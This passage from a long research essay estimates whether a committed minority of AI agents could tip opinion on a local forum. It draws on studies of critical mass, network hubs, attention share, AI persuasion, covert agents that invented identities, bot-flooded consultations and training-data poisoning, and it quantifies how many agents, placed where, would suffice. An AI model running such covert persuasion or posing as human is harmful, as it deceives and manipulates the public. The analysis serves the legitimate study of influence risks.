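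People's confidence rose by about 15 points on factual statements and 7 on value statements, even though their opinions on the value statements had hardly changed. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a short report on the same experiment, adds that on facts, three united opponents raised confidence faster than a lone dissenter did. When opposition grew gradually, confidence rose later but ended higher than with the lone dissenter. People may have treated each agent's change of side as new evidence.

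Some participants had the opposite reaction. When agents sounded repetitive or ignored what participants wrote, these participants suspected coordination and held on to their view more firmly. Some dismissed the two supportive agents as yes-men and took the dissenter more seriously. Agents that changed sides without explanation also aroused suspicion. Agents on one model tend to repeat the same phrases and reasons, so the similarity that makes the street agents lean the same way could also make people suspect them.

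The results on values aren't fully consistent. Song and colleagues found that three agents shifted opinions on social issues more than one did, while Lee and Lee found that the number of opponents had no effect on value questions. The comparisons differ, because in Lee and Lee's experiment two other agents backed the participant against the lone opponent. Song's effect also appeared on only one of the two issues when the researchers analysed them separately. Self-driving cars raise more factual questions, such as how often they crash, than tipping does.

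The street closure raises both kinds of question. Whether shops would lose trade is a factual question, though nobody knows the answer yet, and agents that all take the same side might well shift residents' guesses. They would probably have less effect on how much a resident values parking outside the bakery. Some opponents of the closure might come to accept that shops would keep their trade and still want the street open to cars.

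### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have put a committed minority of AI agents in a group of people discussing a real issue and measured whether the group's majority opinion tipped. Several studies come close, but each lacks an essential part of this design.

*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* tests whether AI agents with a shared bias can tip opinion, but it uses simulated people. It put 80 AI agents among 200 simulated people for 50 rounds. The agents argued against the initial majority view on abortion, Brexit, capitalism and feminism, and simulated opinion moved towards their position on every topic. On feminism, though, supporters became neutral instead of opposed, so the agents weakened the majority without creating an opposing one. Real people may respond differently, since simulated ones react only in the ways their designers built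 in.

Covert AI agents have also taken part in real debates among people. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the tactics such agents used in their writing during a discontinued field experiment. The agents invented identities and profiled the people they answered. Moderators and users objected when they found out. The paper doesn't measure whether the community's opinions changed.

Donkers and Ziegler (2025), in *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, placed 122 people in a simulated social network of AI agents. People in polarized versions of the network perceived more emotion and stronger group identity, and expressed less uncertainty. This shows that agents can set the tone of a discussion, but people were not the majority in the network, so the study could not test whether agents can overturn a human majority.

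Results from experiments with a single agent vary too widely to fill the gap. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, experts followed an AI agent's randomly assigned leaning on 86% of analytical decisions. By contrast, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that covert persuasion by a chatbot barely changed views on basic income.

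The missing experiment would start with many groups that each have a majority view on an issue their members care about. Researchers would then add different numbers of agents that keep arguing the other side, and survey the human members privately. Concealing the agents would raise the same objections as the discontinued field experiment, and disclosing them could change how people respond.

### Where the tipping prediction holds

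Until someone runs such an experiment, Chen's groups are the closest test of the prediction that a minority above the critical mass takes over. The agents took over only when they were 18 of the 24 players. They failed to when they were a third of the group, which is well above the 25% that was enough in Centola's experiments.

Centola's confederates had a harder task than Chen's agents because they had to overturn an established name, while nothing was settled when the agents began. The agents' failure is therefore evidence against applying the 25% figure to AI agents in general, but not against the figure for unwavering confederates who push a simple name.

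A third of the group did stop everyone else from agreeing. This outcome can occur in models where many people keep both words in mind, and in an averaging model where people and agents are both attached to their original positions. It can't occur in a basic naming game, because one side always wins in the end.

A minority of three agents had almost the opposite effect. The agents adapted, and the group agreed a little better on a description that people had shaped. If that result is not due to chance, agents that follow others can strengthen a human majority, as they do in the adoption simulations by Feng and colleagues.

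The street forum resembles this last group by headcount, since its 340 agents in favour are 7.7% of accounts. But they write 42% of the posts, which puts the forum between the groups with eight and twelve agents. If share of posts is the better guide, the most likely result is that residents no longer share a clear position, though most still don't support the closure. A council that expected firm opposition might then take its absence as permission to go ahead.

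## Network structure and the position of AI agents

The street agents write 42% of the forum's posts, but their influence also depends on who reads them, and some members have far more readers than others. In simulations with AI agents, a committed group in the best-connected positions could overturn a convention with about a sixth as many members as a randomly placed group. Other simulations find that the network hardly affects where AI populations end up. The results are compatible because the first simulations involve agents committed to forcing a change, while the others involve uncommitted agents whose drift depends on their underlying model.

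### Why equal numbers have unequal effects

A member's degree is the number of links they have. Suppose the retired teacher's agent has 800 regular readers and the student's forgotten agent has four. Each counts as one committed account, but the teacher's agent reaches 200 times as many people.

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) gives an exact result for a star, a network in which one hub has a link to everyone and nobody else has any other link. Everyone repeatedly averages their own current opinion with their neighbours'. If the hub gives its own opinion the weight α_c and the others give theirs the weight α_l, the hub's opening opinion makes up this share of the final consensus:

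(1 − α_l) / (2 − α_l − α_c)

The hub's share is one half when the two weights are equal, whether it has ten neighbours or 4,399. If the hub keeps a weight of 0.9 on its own opinion and the others keep 0.5, its share is 83%. A committed hub (α_c = 1) has a share of 100%, but even a committed agent with one link would eventually bring everyone to its opinion, because nobody else in this model is stubborn.

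### Ten thousand AI agents at hubs and edges

Passaro, Flint and colleagues measured the effect of position on tipping in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*. They took the responses that Flint and colleagues had recorded from four models with a memory of five meetings, and placed agents with these responses on four kinds of network:

- a fully connected one, equivalent to a well-mixed population
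- a regular one, in which every agent has four links
- a nearly even one, in which most agents have four or five links
- an uneven one, in which half the agents have four or five links and 2.5% have between 36 and 100

The researchers used up to 100,000 agents to study how agreement forms, but measured critical fractions only in populations of 10,000. They located the smallest committed fraction that won at least half the runs to within one percentage point, for the same eleven pairs of words and in both directions. The median critical fractions were:

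| Network | Committed agents at hubs | At random | At low-degree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 2.6% | 16.0% | 34.9% |
| Nearly even | 6.4% | 12.8% | 15.4% |

In every condition, a group at the hubs needed no more members than a randomly placed group, which needed no more than a group at low-degree nodes. On a forum of 4,400 accounts, the percentages for the uneven network would come to about 114 accounts at the hubs, 704 placed at random or 1,536 at low-degree nodes. The 340 street agents would be enough only if they were at the hubs.

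Most of the difference seems to come from how often the committed agents take part. The simulation picks a random link for each meeting and the two agents it connects play, so an agent with ten times as many links has ten times as many meetings. The degree distributions show that on the uneven network, the most connected 2.6% of agents hold about 16% of all link ends, as do a random 16% of agents, while the least connected 34.9% hold about 17%. On the nearly even network, all three groups hold about 13%. So the median group needed roughly the same share of meetings wherever it sat in the network. This matches the result of Mistry and colleagues, whose critical mass was a share of speech. The averages fit less well, because in some conditions even a group at the hubs needed a very large share.

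In seven conditions, all with committed agents at low-degree nodes, the convention fell only when every agent was committed. In fifteen others, all with Llama, it fell with no committed agents.

### Sparse and dense networks

A network is sparse if each member is linked to only a few others, and dense if each is linked to many. For most models, sparse networks were easier to tip than dense ones when the committed agents were placed at random. The table gives median critical fractions for the regular network and the fully connected one. The favoured word is the one that agents tend to settle on in a fully connected population.

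| Model | Overturning the favoured word: four links | Overturning the favoured word: all linked | Overturning the other word: four links | Overturning the other word: all linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 12.8% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 12.2% | 16.6% | 5.1% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 42.2% | 43.5% | 7.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.7% | 23.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

A likely reason is that committed agents cluster by chance. If 10% of a fully connected population is committed, everyone meets a committed agent 10% of the time. If each agent has only four fixed partners, about 66% of agents never meet a committed one, 29% have one as a partner, and 5% have at least two. That 5% hears the new word in at least half of its meetings. Once those agents switch, they use the new word with their other partners, putting the same pressure on them.

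Fixed partners can also protect a convention, because neighbours who agree keep reminding each other of the old word. That may be why Llama's favoured word was harder to overturn on the sparse network, though Passaro and colleagues didn't test this explanation. For QwQ's favoured word, the difficulty showed no consistent trend across the four networks. The network made no significant difference for Llama's other word, because a handful of agents could often overturn it on any of them.

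All the agents in these simulations were AI, and they gained points for matching each other. Residents remember more than five meetings and have reasons for their opinions, so the percentages don't apply to them. Hubs probably still have an advantage among residents, since that advantage depends mainly on who takes part most often.

Even among AI agents, a hub may respond differently from other members. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, told agents how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post, then asked whether they would share it. The agents almost never shared it when 2 of 10 accounts had, but when 20 of 100 had, they shared it with a probability between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. An agent that followed 152 accounts typically became more likely than not to share a post once 8% to 12% of them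 had.

AI agents with many contacts may therefore be both influential and easy to win over. For three of the four posts, large cascades needed fewer initial sharers on a network with hubs than on networks with more evenly spread contacts. The fourth post, about gun rights, needed the fewest initial sharers on the sparsest network, because one sharing contact out of three was usually enough to make an agent share it. Passaro's simulations assume that hubs respond in the same way as other agents. That assumption is harmless when agents see only their last five meetings, but it could mislead on a forum that displays counts. Baumann and Starnini used one small model, told it to maximise engagement and didn't let agents withdraw a post.

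### Conversations with more than two people

Links between pairs represent a forum thread poorly, because several people read the same post and reply in front of each other. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) extends the naming game to groups of any size. A speaker says a name to the whole group. If some listeners don't know the name, they learn it and nobody forgets any names. If all the listeners already know it, the group agrees on it with a fixed probability, which represents people's readiness to give up a name. When the group agrees, everyone in it forgets any other name.

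Simulations of this game used the contacts of 327 people at a French high school, recorded by wearable sensors, in groups of two to five. One randomly chosen person, 0.3% of the population, always used the new name. When groups that could agree did so 34% of the time, that person converted the whole school in 95% of runs. When these groups always agreed, the old name survived.

Reluctance to drop a name can help the minority. A majority in the naming game survives by making waverers forget the new name, but reluctant people keep both names and pass the new one on, much as they do with the stickiness that Thompson and colleagues studied. Too much reluctance prevents either side from winning. With 3% of people committed to the new name, the two names coexisted when readiness to drop a name was low, the new name took over when readiness was in a middle range, and the old name held when readiness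 was high.

The range in which the minority won narrowed as groups grew from two people to five, then widened again in groups as large as 40. A larger group is more likely to include someone who hasn't heard the new name, which blocks agreement, but each agreement it does reach converts more people at once.

The rule for agreement also matters. If one informed listener is enough to make the whole group agree, the equations for groups of three show a minority of 8%, close to the street agents' share of accounts, winning even when people are fully ready to drop a name. On a real thread, though, two supporters can't make everyone else forget their objections. The 0.3% result comes from a model of names, within a limited range of readiness, and Iacopini and colleagues suggest experiments with people as the next step.

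### A tight cluster of agents

Clustering is how much a member's neighbours are linked to each other. A community is a group whose members have many links to each other and few to outsiders. Suppose 40 of the street agents mostly reply to each other in a thread about cycling. Each sees 39 others in favour of the closure, so their view is stable, but it may not spread beyond the thread.

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call a contagion complex if a person needs contact with at least two sources before adopting it. Ten posts from one account count as one source, so this condition is stricter than the repeated exposure in the naming game. People may need several sources because an action is worthwhile only once others have joined, because a claim is more credible when different people make it, because seeing friends adopt something makes it seem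 legitimate, or because feelings grow stronger in a group.

A single link between two communities can carry news, such as the date of the council's vote, but a complex contagion needs a wide bridge, meaning enough links for people on the far side to hear from several sources. If each parent in a school group follows at most one of the 40 agents, no parent gets the second source that a complex contagion needs.

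Agents with unrelated owners are more likely to be scattered than clustered. If the 340 agents are spread at random, a resident who reads four accounts has a 3% chance of reading at least two agents, and a resident who reads 20 accounts has a 46% chance. Residents might treat those agents as independent confirmation, although they run on the same model.

Evidence from people suggests that reinforcement matters. *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) found that, in online communities built for the study, a health behaviour spread farther and faster through clustered networks than through random ones. People were much more likely to adopt the behaviour after signals from several neighbours.

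Beliefs can also spread further among AI agents when their network is clustered. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) gave groups of 30 agents a claim about the next day's temperature. In borderline cases, belief in the claim reached 67% of agents on clustered networks and 43% on random ones. The researchers also added agents that never gave up the belief, then later removed them. If the other agents had already reached consensus, they kept the belief. A cluster of AI agents might therefore keep a view after its committed members are gone.

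However, clustering often hinders spread more than it helps. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, simulated people who adopt with a low probability after hearing from a few sources and a higher one after hearing from enough. If three neighbouring adopters have six links each and others need three sources for the higher probability, the three reach 14 other people at the first step on a random network, nearly all through a single source. On a clustered network they reach only six, but some of the six hear from two or three adopters.

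In most cases the wider reach was worth at least as much as the reinforcement. Even under the most favourable conditions, clustered networks did at least 5% better in only 22% of the combinations of probabilities that the researchers tried. They had an advantage mainly when people almost never adopted without reinforcement and almost always did with it. The advantage shrank when adopters stayed influential for longer. AI agents can keep posting for months, so some of their views would probably spread beyond even a tight cluster. The views most likely to stay inside a cluster are those that people would be embarrassed to adopt on one account's word.

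### Arranging who sees whom

The arrangement of links in a network can favor one group even when everyone has the same number of links. *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues, 2019) showed this in voting games with 2,520 people. Each game had two parties of 12 players. For four minutes, players could change how they intended to vote while they watched a poll of some of the other players' intentions. They earned most if their own party won over 60% of the vote, a quarter as much if the other party did, and nothing if neither did.

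Suppose there are 24 players, 12 yellow and 12 purple, and each sees a poll of six others and appears in six polls. Each party then fills 72 of the 144 places in the polls. In a balanced network, everyone sees three yellow players and three purple ones. Now suppose 18 players see four yellow and two purple, while the other six, all purple themselves, see only purple. Each party still fills 72 places, but three quarters of the players see a yellow majority, because half of purple's places are wasted on players who already agree. By the researchers' measure, this example is exactly as unbalanced as the gerrymandered networks in their experiment.

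| Arrangement | Average vote for the favoured party | Games in which a party passed 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 48% (neither favoured) | 55% |
| Gerrymandered for one party | 57% | 45% |
| Bots placed to help one party | 53% | 18% |
| Both parties mostly see their own side | 51% (neither favoured) | 15% |
| Bots placed to help both parties | 50% (neither favoured) | 0% |

The one-sided bots were six programs that never changed their vote. They made up 25% of the players, the share that was enough to tip Centola's groups, and the researchers chose their positions in the network carefully. Yet they moved the average vote only slightly, and their party didn't win significantly more often than the other. They mainly prevented agreement, as the larger minorities of AI agents did in Chen's tangram groups. Unlike Centola's players, these players had a party to support.

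The result concerns votes rather than beliefs. According to MIT News' *How "information gerrymandering" influences voters*, about half the players voted for the other party when their poll showed it winning, and the payments gave them a reason to. On the street question, the equivalent would be residents who stop opposing the closure because it looks certain. 340 agents would create that impression more effectively in the threads of mild opponents than in a cycling club's. In simulations of larger networks, Stewart and colleagues found that a favourable arrangement could win a majority even for a party half the size of its rival.

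Adding agents can also become counterproductive for whoever places them. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) studied bots meant to encourage cooperation. They simulated a network in which everyone had four links, and scattered bots through it at random. Individuals chose whether to help their neighbours at some loss to themselves, and copied neighbours who did well.

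With the payoffs in the main example, bots that rewarded helpers made cooperation the more common choice once they exceeded about 5% of the network. Bots that did nothing had the same effect above about 17%, because they occupied links through which selfish individuals would have exploited helpful ones. Cooperation peaked when bots made up 40% to 50% of the network and then declined, because so many bots separated the helpers from each other. This suggests that agents with no view on the street could still affect the outcome by taking up places in residents' feeds, though it doesn't show an opinion spreading, since nobody copied the bots in the basic model.

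### When the network hardly matters

Dhayalkar found that network structure had almost no effect on AI populations. The large simulations used 27 networks that differed in density and in how unevenly the links were spread. Algebraic connectivity, which reflects how hard a network is to split into separate parts, governs how fast people agree in averaging models. In these simulations, neither it nor the average number of links explained any of the variation in the final average belief. In groups of 12 real agents, changing the network moved the final confidence in false statements by at most 0.11, while changing the language model moved it by up to 0.82.

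Two other studies had similar findings. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), one sentence about where to start searching changed a group's payoff more than three times as much as the full range of network effects. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agents on denser networks agreed faster and more closely, but that biases from training strongly influenced what they agreed on.

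These findings seem to contradict Passaro's, but the tasks differ. In Passaro's task, committed agents have to move a population from one stable convention to the other, and their positions determine how often they can influence it. Dhayalkar's agents instead mostly drifted towards a numerical belief that depended on their model. Once every agent holds that belief, it makes no difference which agents are linked, so rearranging the links can change how quickly the population reaches it but not which belief it reaches.

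Dhayalkar varied the number of stubborn agents but not their positions, so the study doesn't test whether stubborn agents would be more effective as hubs. When Passaro and colleagues left out committed agents, they also found that the network rarely mattered. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. One exception was GPT-4o's choice between "she" and "he". Fully connected populations nearly always settled on "she", while most populations in which each agent had four links settled on "he".

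Residents don't share a bias the way copies of one model do. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, an AI agent at a hub would get a larger share of residents' attention and move their average opinion further. For a convention such as the name of the plan, a few agents at hubs could determine whether an attempt to change it fails or everyone switches.

### Which structures change the threshold most

The list runs from the largest and most consistent effects on the number of committed agents needed to the least certain.

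1. **Agents at hubs lower it.** Hubs cut the median requirement to a sixth on an uneven network and to half on a nearly even one. The evidence is from simulations of AI agents, and models of talkative minorities agree with it.
2. **Agents at the edges raise it.** On the uneven network they needed about twice as many members as a random group, in the same simulations.
3. **Few fixed contacts usually lower it.** The requirement fell by more than half for Phi-4 but rose for Llama's favoured word.
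4. **Polls or feeds tilted towards one side probably lower it.** This is the only item with a direct test on people in which some players never changed sides, but the experiment measured votes rather than a critical mass, and the shifts were modest.
5. **Narrow bridges around a cluster of agents raise it if people need several sources.** An experiment with people supports the need for reinforcement, while simulations suggest that wider reach often matters more.
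6. **Group conversations can lower it or raise it.** The result depends on group size, on the rule for agreement and on how readily people drop a name, and so far it comes only from models.

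## How large a share of AI agents would be needed

The argument's third premise is that AI agents supply a large enough share of the influence people receive to tip their opinions. That share depends on how many agents there are, how often they post, how many people see their posts and how seriously readers take them. On a forum where 5% of accounts are agents, their share of influence might be about 14%, which is above the threshold in the naming game but below the 25% threshold in Centola's experiments. The share could be several times higher or lower, mainly because nobody has good data on who sees the agents' posts.

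### From accounts to attention

To estimate the agents' attention share, multiply the number of agents by three quantities that compare an agent with a person: posts per account (r), visibility per post (v) and the weight readers give each post (w). A person scores 1 on all three. If N_AI is the number of agents and N_people the number of people, the attention share is

a = N_AI r v w / (N_AI r v w + N_people)

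Suppose 500 of a forum's 10,000 accounts are agents, and each agent posts six times as often as a person. The agents then write 3,000 posts for every 9,500 that people write, or 24% of the total. If all posts are equally visible but readers give the agents' posts half as much weight as people's posts, the 3,000 count as 1,500, and their share of attention is 1,500/11,000, or 13.6%.

| Model or experiment | Critical mass | Result at a 13.6% attention share |
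|---|---|---|
| Naming game, only the listener learns | 7.2% | The majority collapses |
| Naming game, original rule | 9.8% | The majority collapses |
| Centola's experiments with people | 25% | The majority holds |
| Friedkin–Johnsen model, λ = 0.3 | None | Average opinion moves 24% of the way to the agents' |

In the last row, the residents' average opinion would move from 0.3 to about 0.44 if the agents expressed an opinion of 0.9. Most residents would probably still oppose the agents' position.

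The street forum's figure is higher because its agents post ten times as often as residents. At half weight, the 340 agents in favour of the closure have a 28% share of attention, above every critical mass in the table.

Both estimates assume that the agents never move from their leaning. If the 500 agents keep only half their weight on it, they have the same effect as a 6.8% share of committed agents. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, they move average opinion 14% of the way instead of 24%.

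### Attention in place of headcount

These critical masses come from populations in which everyone takes part equally often, so using attention share in place of headcount is generally an approximation. The substitution is exact in the listener-only naming game, where 500 talkative agents have the same effect as 1,360 quiet ones. It is inexact in the original game, where people also learn when they speak, because a resident who posts may never get an answer from an agent. Centola's 25% could be a share of either members or messages.

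The approximation probably overstates the agents' influence when they repeat themselves. A reader who recognises an account may learn nothing from its sixth post of the day. If only each account's first post of the day counted, the 500 agents would have an attention share of 2.6%.

"Half weight" can also mean two things. If readers skip half of the agents' posts and treat the rest normally, 13.6% is the chance that the next post they take in comes from an agent, and the naming game can use that number. If they read all of the agents' posts but only half believe them, the averaging model still works, but the naming game can't represent this because it doesn't allow a word to be half learned.

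A larger problem is that residents don't form their opinions only on the forum. Suppose they get a third of what they hear about the issue there, and the rest from family, neighbours and the local paper, where there are no agents. The agents' share of residents' attention would then fall from 13.6% to 4.5%, below every critical mass in the table. Even the street agents' share would fall from 28% to 9.4%.

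*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of protection on a large scale. About 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio was the most widely used news source across 38 African countries. But many journalists, politicians, teachers and religious leaders are online. They may repeat a view they saw there, and their listeners would have no way to tell that it started with an AI agent.

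### Which input matters most

The formula is simpler when written as odds:

a / (1 − a) = (N_AI / N_people) × r × v × w

Doubling any input on the right doubles the odds, which in the example raises the attention share from 13.6% to 24%. Halving any input lowers the share to 7.3%. Since the same proportional change in any input has the same effect, the input that varies most in practice matters most. The table changes one input at a time over an illustrative range.

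| Input | Value in the example | Low value and result | High value and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' share of accounts | 5% | 1%: 2.9% | 10%: 25% |
| Posts per agent (person = 1) | 6 | 1: 2.6% | 30: 44% |
| Visibility per post (person = 1) | 1 | 0.2: 3.1% | 5: 44% |
| Weight per post (person = 1) | 0.5 | 0.25: 7.3% | 1: 24% |

Posting rate and visibility vary the most. A program can post a thousand times a day, but a platform can show its posts to nobody. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) similarly judge that exposure to online content in general varies far more than its persuasiveness, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion.

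These two inputs often work against each other, since an account that posts constantly is easy to catch. According to *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), LinkedIn blocked billions of automated attempts to comment within a few months, so those attempts had zero visibility.

Rearranging the same formula gives the share of accounts that would have to be agents. The first column below is r × v × w, the influence of one agent compared with one person.

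| Influence of one agent | To reach 9.8% (naming game) | To move average opinion from 0.3 to 0.5 | To reach 25% (experiments with people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% of accounts | 35% | 40% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 21% | 25% |
| 3 (as in the example) | 3.5% | 8.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| 30 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.1% |

The required share of AI agents ranges from less than 1% of accounts to 40%, mostly because of differences in the agents' influence rather than the choice of threshold. The share changes by a factor of 35 or more between the top and bottom rows, but by a factor of only about two to three when the human experiment replaces the naming game. The middle column uses the Friedkin–Johnsen model with λ = 0.3 and agents that express an opinion of 0.9.

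### How much online text comes from AI

There seems to be no reliable count of how many accounts on any major platform are AI agents. The available figures measure AI-written text and don't separate agents from people who use AI to write.

The most detailed figures come from Pangram Labs, which makes AI detectors. PPC Land reports that in April 2026 the company released a browser extension that checks social media posts as the user scrolls past them. The Decoder gives the share of posts that were entirely AI-generated from April to June. The last column below shows the share of attention agents would have if they had written all of the shorter AI posts and readers gave those posts half weight.

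| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Longer posts | Highest attention share for agents, shorter posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% | 18% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% | 16% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% | 6% |
| X | 9% | 29% | 5% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% | 1.5% |

The average across everything the extension scanned was 13.8%, according to Pangram's report as quoted in *As social networks fill up with AI slop*. Unlike a count of all posts, the extension records what people had on their screens, so its figures already account for visibility. But people who install an AI detector may not read the same things as everyone else. The table also leaves out posts under 50 words, which are common on X and in replies.

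The last column is far too high as an estimate of agents' influence. Much of the AI text on LinkedIn comes from people who post it under their own names. 404 Media quotes Pangram's finding that people readily let AI speak for them in professional settings, but less so on casual, anonymous platforms. These people resemble the users of the editing assistant that Tsirtsis and colleagues modelled more than they resemble AI agents. The posts also cover every subject, and on most subjects the models have no shared bias.

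Reddit's figures are probably the most relevant to the street forum, and its 3% for shorter posts is the lowest in the table. The Decoder adds that people wrote 98% of Reddit replies. AI text was more common in the posts that open a thread, which may have disproportionate influence because every reader sees them first.

Other widely quoted numbers don't measure the share of posts written by AI. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language webpages collected in July 2026, and on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. These are webpages, including shops and company sites, rather than posts. The study is still a useful check on detectors, because its software, also from Pangram, flagged about 1% of .com pages from January 2021, when hardly any AI text existed. If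 the error rate on Reddit were similar, a good part of Reddit's 3% would be false alarms. Fortune (2026) reports that bots made 61.9% of search requests in late August, by the web company Cloudflare's count. But a bot requesting a page is reading it, and human visitors don't see the bot.

Posting rates are just as uncertain. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) counted 228,684 posts from more than 39,500 accounts over 17 days on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents. That is about one post per account every three days, a rate many people on an ordinary forum would match. The same data included coordinated campaigns that could produce thousands of posts in minutes. Moltbook has no human members to compare with, so the factor of six in the example remains an assumption. The right factor might be nearer one for the average agent and in the thousands for a few.

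### What one conversation changes

The weight readers give to AI is the best-studied input, though mostly in private conversations rather than on forums. Hackenburg and Wagner's team ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people chatted by text about a British policy issue for a median of 14 minutes with either an AI model or a human persuader, without knowing which. The table shows how far their agreement with the persuader's position moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated.

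| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. If these results also applied to posts, a weight of one half would be much too low. The AI models were 2.7 times as persuasive as the randomly chosen people, and a weight of 2.7 would raise the attention share in the example to 46%.

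These results probably don't carry over to forum posts. The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it wrote, about 300 words per reply within a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached ones. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the shift in opinion very well, whether or not the claims were true. The AI averaged 37 claims per conversation, and a forum post can't address a reader's particular doubts with that many.

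*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with 76,977 participants, had some of them only read a 200-word message by an AI model, which is a closer equivalent of a post. A conversation with the same model was 41% to 52% more persuasive, which implies that the message alone moved people about 7 points. That is a large effect for one short text, but these participants were paid to read it, had no replies to compare it with and answered questions straight afterwards.

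People moved less when the subject was a presidential candidate. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, assigned people to talk to an AI model that argued for a leading candidate in the United States, Canada or Poland. In the American experiment, over 2,300 participants chatted for about six minutes. Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump and Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Chatbots that argued for a person's own candidate had little effect. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and few people would choose to sit through such a chat.

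Most of the persuasive effect fades. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and Tappin's team, 36% to 42% of the shift remained after a month. In Lin's study, about a third remained, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The 2026 study had the longest follow-up, reaching 2,782 people five to ten months later. Among them, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of the original, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

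These figures suggest that the effect on opinions drops quickly at first and then levels off. If 60% of the remaining effect disappeared every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months. The Friedkin–Johnsen model fits the quick drop but not the small effect that lasts.

Agents on a forum stay there, so the effect of repeated contact matters more than the effect of one chat. If the lasting effects of each conversation added up, seven conversations would leave a shift about as large as the initial shift from one. Nobody has shown that they add up, and the eight-week trial of covert persuasion, which barely changed views on basic income, suggests they may not.

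The weight could also fall if people know that AI wrote a message or suspect that it is biased. Hackenburg and Wagner's team cite research in which labeling a message as AI-written didn't make it less persuasive. However, Chen's tangram players were less willing to adopt wording they attributed to AI, at least when there were few agents. Suspected bias may reduce persuasion more than a label does. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for the view most economists hold, and it persuaded people less when they perceived it as politically biased. Residents who notice that every agent supports the street closure might discount all of them.

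A weight between one half and one seems reasonable for an agent's post. That puts the attention share in the example between 14% and 24%, if the agents' posts are as visible as everyone else's and residents get most of their information from the forum.

### Bots and swarms outside the laboratory

Eady and colleagues (2023) found no detectable effect from the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, a result that Schroeder and colleagues cite in their *Science* article of January 2026. One percent of users saw 70% of the material, about 230 times as much per person as other users saw.

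The same unevenness would weaken the agents' influence in the example. Suppose 1% of residents received 70% of the agents' exposure. Their attention share would be 92%, and everyone else's would be 4.6%, which is below all the critical masses. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, average opinion would move only 11% of the way to the agents' position instead of 24%. An average attention share can therefore look dangerous even when few people have much exposure to the agents.

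The *Science* article argues that AI removes some of the limits on such campaigns. A human-run operation is expensive and slow to adjust, whereas a swarm of AI agents could post around the clock, look for receptive communities and test many versions of a message. This would raise the posting rate, visibility and weight in the formula. The article presents these effects as possibilities that depend on how platforms respond. It also describes a network of pro-Kremlin websites whose text seems intended for the programs that gather training data, since few people visit the sites. Even with no attention share, the network could change the leaning of every agent that runs on a model trained on its text.

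Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues judge that, by October 2026, there was still no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. They expect people and AI to run campaigns together first. They mention one state-backed campaign that produced more articles after it adopted AI, with no loss of credibility in a survey experiment. More posts at the same weight would increase the campaign's attention share, but only if more people saw them.

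A lack of evidence for swarms is less reassuring than it would be for cruder bots, because a good swarm would be hard to recognise. Investigators also look for an organiser, and the street forum's agents have none, so we can learn little about the forum from the search for swarms.

Automated responses have reached governments. In October 2026, Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a study of the British government's 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping. The health department had identified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses, or 76%, as coming from bots, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that 81.3% of respondents opposed restrictions on disposable vapes when the bots were included, but 79.6% supported restrictions when the bots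 were excluded.

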